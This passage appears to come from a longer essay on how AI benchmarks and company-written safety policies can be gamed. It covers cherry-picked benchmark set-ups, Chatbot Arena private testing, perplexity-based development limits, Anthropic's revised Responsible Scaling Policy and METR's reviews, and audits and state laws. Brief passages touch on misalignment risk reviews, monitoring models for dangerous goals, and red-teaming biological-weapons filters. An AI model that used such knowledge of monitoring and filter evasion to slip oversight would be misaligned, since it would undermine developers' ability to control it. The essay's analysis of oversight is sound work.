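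Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules, while the design states what ability the test should measure and gives evidence that the scores measure it. Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose publisher keeps the live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict later grades.

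Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly all its questions, model outputs and scoring code, so critics can find bad questions and scoring mistakes, but companies can also train on the published material. With a private test, the public has to trust the people who hold the questions, who may have conflicts of interest. Scale AI runs private tests called SEAL and also sells training data to AI companies. A client's model might do well on SEAL because Scale's training data resembled the test, even if no questions leaked.

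Private questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs on a company's computers, the tester has to send the company every question, and the company can keep a copy. Truong and colleagues therefore favour replacing the questions regularly.

FrontierMath shows another weakness, because its questions were hidden from the public and OpenAI's competitors but not from OpenAI. Private questions make a comparison fair only when they are hidden from every company being compared. The face recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, come closer to this. NIST withholds its test images from every participating company and has no product of its own to sell.

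### 500 tasks, or 489, or 477

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. For years AI companies compared their scores on it in announcements, although they had run it in different ways.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 attempts, then went back to five for Opus 4.7. OpenAI was more consistent, but from o3-mini onwards it used only 477 tasks. Google averaged ten attempts for Gemini 3.

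Leaving out tasks can by itself raise a model's score enough to move it from third place to first in a press release. A model that solves 350 tasks and would fail every omitted one scores 70.0% on the full set of 500, 71.6% on 489 tasks and 73.4% on 477.

The effect of extra attempts depends on how a company counts them. If a model solves a task half the time, averaging 25 attempts still gives about 50%, with less noise. If the company counts the task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the figure rises to 87.5%. A company can also score only the model's most common answer. OpenAI did this on AIME, a mathematics contest, with 64 answers per question for o1 and eight for o3. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, its most common answer will nearly always be correct.

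There are innocent reasons for most of these choices. In the rush before a launch, some planned attempts may fail for technical reasons. Companies also train their models to work with particular tools, so forcing every model to use the same ones could understate how well a model would perform for customers. Reporting one score from the company's preferred set-up and another from a common set-up would address this problem.

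Scores on a benchmark can differ widely when several testing choices change together. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, and it solved about 10% of the problems, compared with about 25% in OpenAI's announcement. The public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its model more computing time, and the set of problems had changed. Both scores could have been reported honestly, but a customer who bought o3 because of OpenAI's score would have received a model that scored much lower in Epoch AI's test.

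### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, should be harder to influence because no company writes the questions and nobody can memorise them in advance. Visitors ask any question they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method then turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents.

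*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

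If 27 versions are equally good, their measured scores will still differ by luck, because each score depends on which visitors happened to vote. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. A single version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about two standard errors too high.

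Singh and colleagues report margins of error of about plus or minus 21 points for two Arena tests of a small model. If these are 95% margins, as is usual, the standard error is about 11 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
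| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A 22-point advantage is a small difference in quality, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against an otherwise equal model, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

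Versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real, and a company that releases the version people liked most gives its customers a better product. The part due to luck disappears if the winner has to start again with fresh votes. If its old votes still count and it collects an equal number of new ones, half of that part remains. Nobody outside Meta and the Arena can say how much Meta gained, because the scores of its other versions are not public. Simulations don't settle the question either, since Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

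Private testing also gives a company data, since it can train on the questions visitors ask each version. By the same study's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, raising the Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. So a company can fit its model to the Arena's visitors without seeing their questions in advance.

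Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models competed on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw their model less often than those of bigger rivals. They disclosed this and accepted that there are good reasons for some private testing, such as trying out a model before release. They mainly proposed publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a stated number of private versions, perhaps three at a time.

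### Which scores reach the announcement

A company can make the same kind of selection across benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 large AI developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2%, or about 146, appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few were widely used, including AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to emphasise.

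These counts measure use, so they don't show how many of the benchmarks the developers wrote. Only one company may use an academic test, and rivals may adopt a test that a company wrote, as some did with SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks OpenAI helped select. A benchmark that appears only once isn't necessarily a sign of cherry-picking, either. Developers of medical models and coding tools have good reason to report different tests, and developers drop tests that have become too easy.

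Still, this pattern makes models hard to compare and selective reporting hard to detect. A reader who sees ten good scores can't tell whether the company ran ten tests or fifty. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. If a company committed to a list of tests before training a model, that would remove much of the doubt, because readers would notice a missing score.

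### Borrowing the name of a standard

Governments have started to rely on this kind of evidence. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. Abdu and Jacobs think the word "standards" is misleading here. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts in the subject develop and a recognised body usually approves. Calling a company's test a standard implies that all of this has happened.

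Most benchmarks were written without that kind of agreement, and some without much relevant expertise. GPT-4's passing score on the American bar exam made headlines, but a lawyer's job is different from the exam. UL's requirement for hair dryers dealt with a specific danger, and an engineer could check whether the current stopped. Other AI tests give scores for "fairness" or "ethics", and it is much less clear how a model with a high fairness score will treat a loan applicant. Abdu and Jacobs argue that treating such scores as standards moves authority from specialists in fields like civil rights and consumer protection to AI engineers.

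HealthBench is a partial exception, because physicians wrote its criteria, but OpenAI recruited them and chose how to combine their judgements. It may be an excellent test, but it isn't a consensus standard, because no medical society approved it and nobody would be obliged to answer a patients' group that disagreed with a criterion.

### "The company wrote it, so the score is not credible"

Put step by step, this common complaint runs as follows:

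1. The company wrote the benchmark.
2. The company gains from a high score.
3. A company in that position will tilt the test in its own favour.
4. So the score overstates how good its model is.
5. So nobody should believe the score.

The second premise is usually true, but the third is too strong. When OpenAI launched GDPval, the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Professionals judged its work as good as or better than a person's in 47.6% of cases, compared with 38.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI published these results, which suggest that it did not design the test for GPT-5 to win.

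Anthropic's win on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark, is good evidence that OpenAI did not crudely tilt the test in its own favor. But publishing a loss also made OpenAI's later claims on the same test more believable, so honesty had commercial value too. More importantly, GDPval both ranks models and compares them with human professionals. Anthropic's win suggests that the ranking was fair, but it doesn't show that the models were close to professional level. On that question OpenAI and Anthropic have the same interest, since both sell AI to employers.

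The first premise wrongly focuses on who writes a test. Epoch AI, not OpenAI, wrote FrontierMath, and members of the public write the Arena's questions. Both tests drew doubts because of what a company could see or choose to leave out. A company can have four kinds of control over a test: writing it, paying for it, running it and deciding what to publish.

A company's stake in a result is a good reason to wait for someone else to repeat the test, but a poor reason to ignore the result after that. Most of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for a competitor, but anyone with access to the Arena can enter the same model twice and compare the scores. Similarly, a hospital that distrusts HealthBench can run it on several models and have its own doctors mark the answers.

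### Testers who need the companies

Organizations that repeat the tests may also depend on AI companies. Epoch AI has accepted further commissions from OpenAI to write harder problems. It remains free to publish OpenAI's scores, good or bad, and it promised to tell contributors about industry funding before they take part. But it could lose a large client by publishing a result that embarrassed OpenAI, and OpenAI owns even the holdout problems that make an independent check possible. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests whether attackers can make AI systems misbehave, has run contests sponsored partly by AI companies, and companies such as Anthropic have used its tests to support claims about their models. A poor result might discourage a company from working with Gray Swan again.

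None of this shows that either tester has softened a result. Their position resembles UL's after the insurers stopped paying, but it is weaker because manufacturers needed UL's mark to satisfy city inspectors, whereas no AI company needs a particular tester's score to sell a model.

Access to models can matter as much as money. A tester who wants results ready for launch day needs the model in advance, and the company decides who gets it. METR, which reviews AI companies' safety claims, also relies on those companies for internal data. Later tests are more independent because anybody can pay to test a model once it is on sale, but by then the company's own figures have been in the news for weeks.

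A tester would have less to fear if it had many funders, none of them essential and none with a seat on its board. Large buyers could also help. If a government department refused to consider any model without scores from an outside tester under a common set-up, a company would lose more by skipping the test than by getting a mediocre result. Random assignment of inspectors, which worked well in Gujarat as part of a package, would be harder to copy in AI because few groups can test the most advanced models, and learning to judge research mathematics takes much longer than learning to measure smoke.

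### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a measurement to limit AI development as well as describe it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity. He also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which companies would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before each step up in capability.

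Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Researchers then try it on text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that really came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average over *n* tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss:

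log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (lower is better) when OpenAI tested its models on some of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of 37%. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a score between 0.68 and 0.70, equivalent to a probability of about 50%.

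A company can't lower its model's pre-training perplexity by allowing more attempts or by highlighting a different test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a definite number. They support limiting it to slow AI development, although they think other ways of doing so would be better.

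Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. Companies could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

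According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4o's pretraining loss would have allowed o3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's published figures, GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4 in pretraining, although it came nearly three years later.

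Outside evidence supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best of these models overall, with a 95% margin of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, especially since a cap would give companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

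A company could still game the measure. Larsen and colleagues note that a model could be very capable without using the letter "Z". Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a company trains its model to give those tokens almost no probability, so that each has a loss of 100. The average loss rises by 0.1, a third of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the range that worried Pachocki, while the model stays almost as useful. An inspector with access to the model could spot such a crude trick, but might miss a more careful one.

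Even honest companies would get figures that are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.57. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this particular problem.

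Both companies have a stake in which measure is chosen. Anthropic has a reason to resist one that makes its models look closer to the limit. OpenAI made most of its progress between 2023 and late 2025 after pretraining, in stages that a perplexity limit would not restrict. Each also gave something up by disclosing its loss figures, because competitors can use them to judge its progress. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself acknowledged that companies are hard to compare and that later training brings gains, so the two chief scientists disagree less about the facts than about how useful a flawed limit is.

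OpenAI's proposal also leaves open where the limits would be. Pachocki's version would stop development at a stated figure until companies had met a stated condition, so Downes (2026) is too harsh on it in *People must remain in control of the future*, which treats the proposal as having no limits. But if the companies choose the figure and the condition, and judge for themselves whether they have met it, they can also move the limit when they get close to it.

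To apply a shared limit, companies would have to test their models on the same text, and none of them could have used that text in training. OpenAI's source code wouldn't work, because OpenAI would be very unlikely to give it to Anthropic, and OpenAI's own models may be unusually good at predicting code in the company's style. Someone outside the companies would have to collect the text, keep it secret and run every model on it.

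## Safety policies that AI companies write for themselves

In September 2023, three years before OpenAI proposed common limits on AI development, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a frontier safety policy. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

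### How a policy works, and what its author controls

An AI company writes every part of its frontier safety policy: the dangerous capabilities it will test for, how it will test for them, the thresholds, the safeguards it promises for models that cross them, and how it may change any of these.

One capability covered by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as rewritten in February, is speeding up AI research. If AI systems did most of that research, dangerous models might arrive faster than people could test them. The policy sets the threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

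Readers noticed that Anthropic's threshold could refer either to researchers' productivity or to how fast AI capabilities improve. Suppose AI makes each researcher twice as productive, but they still share the same chips for experiments, so models improve only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold on the first reading but be well short of it on the second. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the second reading and described this as a clarification. That reading is more sensible because the danger comes from fast-improving models, but it probably also makes the threshold harder to reach.

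Anthropic controls the tests too. It originally committed to particular tests, but since October 2024 it has relied on a broader argument about how far its models are from each threshold. It said that fixed tests may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Those are fair points, but outsiders can more easily tell when a company has failed a fixed test than when it has made a weak argument.

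For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself and those it recommends for the industry as a whole. Its own plans for the research threshold include recording and analysing all critical development work, and checking its models for dangerous goals. Its recommendations for the industry go much further, including protection against malicious insiders as senior as the chief executive, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

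The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve a decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create similar risks.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Nobody outside the company has a vote, and there is no waiting period. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's share prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

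OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the danger. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that it might adopt the measures only if other companies adopted similar ones. Outsiders can check OpenAI's clause more easily because it requires an announcement, but each company still judges for itself whether its competitors' actions justify weaker safeguards.

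### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it was dropping its promise partly because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that they were safe. But passing did not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory study finished.

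Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards more capable models would need. It cited the research institute RAND, which had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Its main argument, in the policy itself, concerns competitors:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
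2. If one of them pauses and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The company that paused falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research.
4. So a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

The conclusion depends on how much good the careful company does by staying at the front, and the company has an obvious reason to overestimate that. Its own releases may also push competitors to move faster. Every leading company can make the same argument, so if they all accept it, none will stop. The Forest Stewardship Council's defence that "there are only weaker alternatives" has the same weakness. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

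Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change openly. It could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Semafor reported that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But in the story behind that phrase, Odysseus has his crew tie him up because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A promise to pause is likewise most useful when the company no longer wants to keep it.

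Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give such promises no weight. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it did not break its own procedure. But people who joined or supported the company because of its commitments had reason to think they would be harder to cancel.

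Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model also has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation exists. Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, although that is when a race would be most dangerous.

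### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

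If such an estimate had a standard error of 0.2 and was equally likely to be too high or too low, a reading of 1.97 would leave a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance. But readers of the public version could not know how close the estimate was to two.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

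Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

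Here Anthropic applied its rule earlier than it had to, since it could have waited for a model that clearly qualified. METR's review may not have prompted the decision, because the company had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful, since investors can sue over misleading statements in a share prospectus.

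Crossing a threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause under the original policy, but under the new one it mainly leads to more security work, monitoring and reporting. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the complaint that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

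The signatures are good evidence that Anthropic has lost moral legitimacy with some people whose approval it might want. They are weaker evidence about how safe its models are, because most signatories had not seen the company's private data. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they may have disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

### Reviewers who need an invitation

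METR has had better access than most critics. In May 2026 it published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report, the second of which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). A good reviewer can therefore improve a company's risk report as well as grade it.

The October review was more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, METR made minor changes to wording and improved some of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions.

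METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or training. Its reassurance is therefore likely to weaken as models become more capable, whereas evidence that the safeguards worked well might have remained useful for longer. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review written by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer of the risks of Claude models.

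In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors had, with no right to veto what METR published about risk, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But greater access brought more secrecy, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it was not free to discuss.

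Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That could be a good safety reason to withhold it, since the assessment was about the danger of fast progress. It is also a good commercial reason, and readers cannot tell which mattered more.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or whose family members, partners or housemates work there, but they don't mention ordinary friendships.

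After SE Gyges wrote in September, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in October and November. Those disagreements are some evidence that friendships have not kept METR quiet. But SE Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, and the later reviews don't change that. METR can publish faults but can't order the company to fix them. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes a similar warning from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group. Bogen wants companies to be required to fix the problems that outside testers find, and she wants clear rules about who is responsible for what.

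### Laws that hold companies to their own words

State laws have given these policies some of the legal force they lacked. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027 but allow only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered.

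These laws resemble incorporation by reference, because they give a private text legal force. But unlike a Philadelphia builder, who has to follow steel standards that someone else wrote, an AI company has to follow a text that it wrote and can revise. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can still weaken its framework, but this rule makes it harder to do so quietly.

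The law also does not necessarily apply to a company's best-known promises. Anthropic meets the new requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore make more cautious promises in the document that regulators can enforce than in its voluntary policy.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors check. If they check companies only against their own promises, companies will have a reason to make those promises vague. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after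 its own three-month deadline. An auditor could have found that lapse easily, but would have had no lapse to find if the company had promised only to test "regularly".

### An auditor by 31 December

The White House chose a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no means of enforcement. President Trump, who opposes federal legislation on the subject, called the agreement "morally binding".

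The companies agreed on deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

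Each company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. It also has an extra month to write the internal standards for its controls. An auditor who starts in January may therefore have only the accord's broad requirements to audit against at first, and later standards written by her client. A company could choose a strict auditor and write demanding standards, but the arrangement doesn't require it to.

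Defenders can reasonably call this a first step, as Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did. Six competitors agreed to something specific within a few months, which Congress had not done. If the auditors publish useful findings, buyers and legislators may come to expect them. OpenAI already supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and several companies are discussing a joint standards body.

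### What a better audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding system. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including model internals, training methods and records of safety decisions. They would examine the whole company, not just the models it sells, because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside uses it.

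Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet possible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the first as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

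METR's two autumn assessments show why levels would help. The October one relied on a single document, while the November one drew on extensive private data. They deserve different amounts of trust, though a newspaper might describe both as independent reviews. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the assumptions behind its conclusions and to lapse when those no longer hold. METR's October conclusion, for example, might lapse when Anthropic released a much more capable model.

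To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties to AI companies and to wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

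| | Who picks the auditor or reviewer | What she checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The company's reasoning, evidence and redactions | A redacted risk report and the reviewer's comments |
| Joint Commitment | Each company | Broad requirements in the accord | The company's plan for controls |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Terms that limit shopping around | The company's claims, its policies, the law and good practice | A summary or redacted report |

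Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees American companies' financial auditors. It could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. This would address a weakness in the Joint Commitment, under which careless auditors have little to lose except their reputation.

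Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They bring useful experience, but they also have a stake in the paper's conclusions, as UL did in codes that led inspectors to ask for tested equipment. The paper is more open than most standards committees, though, because it lists each contributor's employer on its first page.

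### Whether the rules move when they begin to bind

The best argument for letting companies write the first rules is that hardly anyone else could have in 2023. GovAI describes their policies as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. The policies also changed how companies behaved. Anthropic developed better filters for weapons-related requests to meet its own standard, and in May 2025 it put its stronger safeguards into use without being sure that its models needed them.

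Public goals can have a similar effect. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided it had succeeded.

Critics suspect that companies keep such rules only until they become expensive. Some of Anthropic's revisions fit that suspicion:

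| Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| October 2024: the interval between tests rises from three months to six | The latest tests had been three days late |
| May 2025: a security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Anthropic began using that standard the same month |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops the promise to pause | It was finding one of its research thresholds harder to rule out |
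| April 2026: the trust gains power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers | In February, no model had yet required such a review |

The timing alone proves little, because a company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, so even an honest company would make many of its changes then. But if learning were the whole explanation, some of the changes should have made it harder to release a model. Anthropic did add new thresholds in March 2025, and its rules on reporting and outside review have become stricter, but the rules that could have delayed a model have mostly become looser. Rival forest labels changed in a similar way, copying one another's audits more readily than one another's limits on logging.

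Anthropic's policy has worked best where compliance was affordable. The company kept its promise to apply stronger safeguards, whose cost it described in 2025 as reasonable. It withdrew its promise to pause, which could have cost far more to keep, before that promise was tested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's record is a good reason to prefer a requirement for the most expensive safeguards.

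Legislators could let AI companies draft their own safety rules, to make use of the companies' expertise, but make those rules harder to weaken. They could require several months' notice before a company loosens a threshold or a safeguard, which would give employees, customers and regulators time to object and prevent the company from changing its rules just before it releases a model. They could also let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

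## Joint standards bodies for AI

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set common safety rules for testing and auditing the most capable models. In 1896, competing electrical rules had led rival industries to hold a conference and write a single code. That conference included insurers, who paid for fire damage, whereas the three companies behind the Authority all sell the products it would judge.

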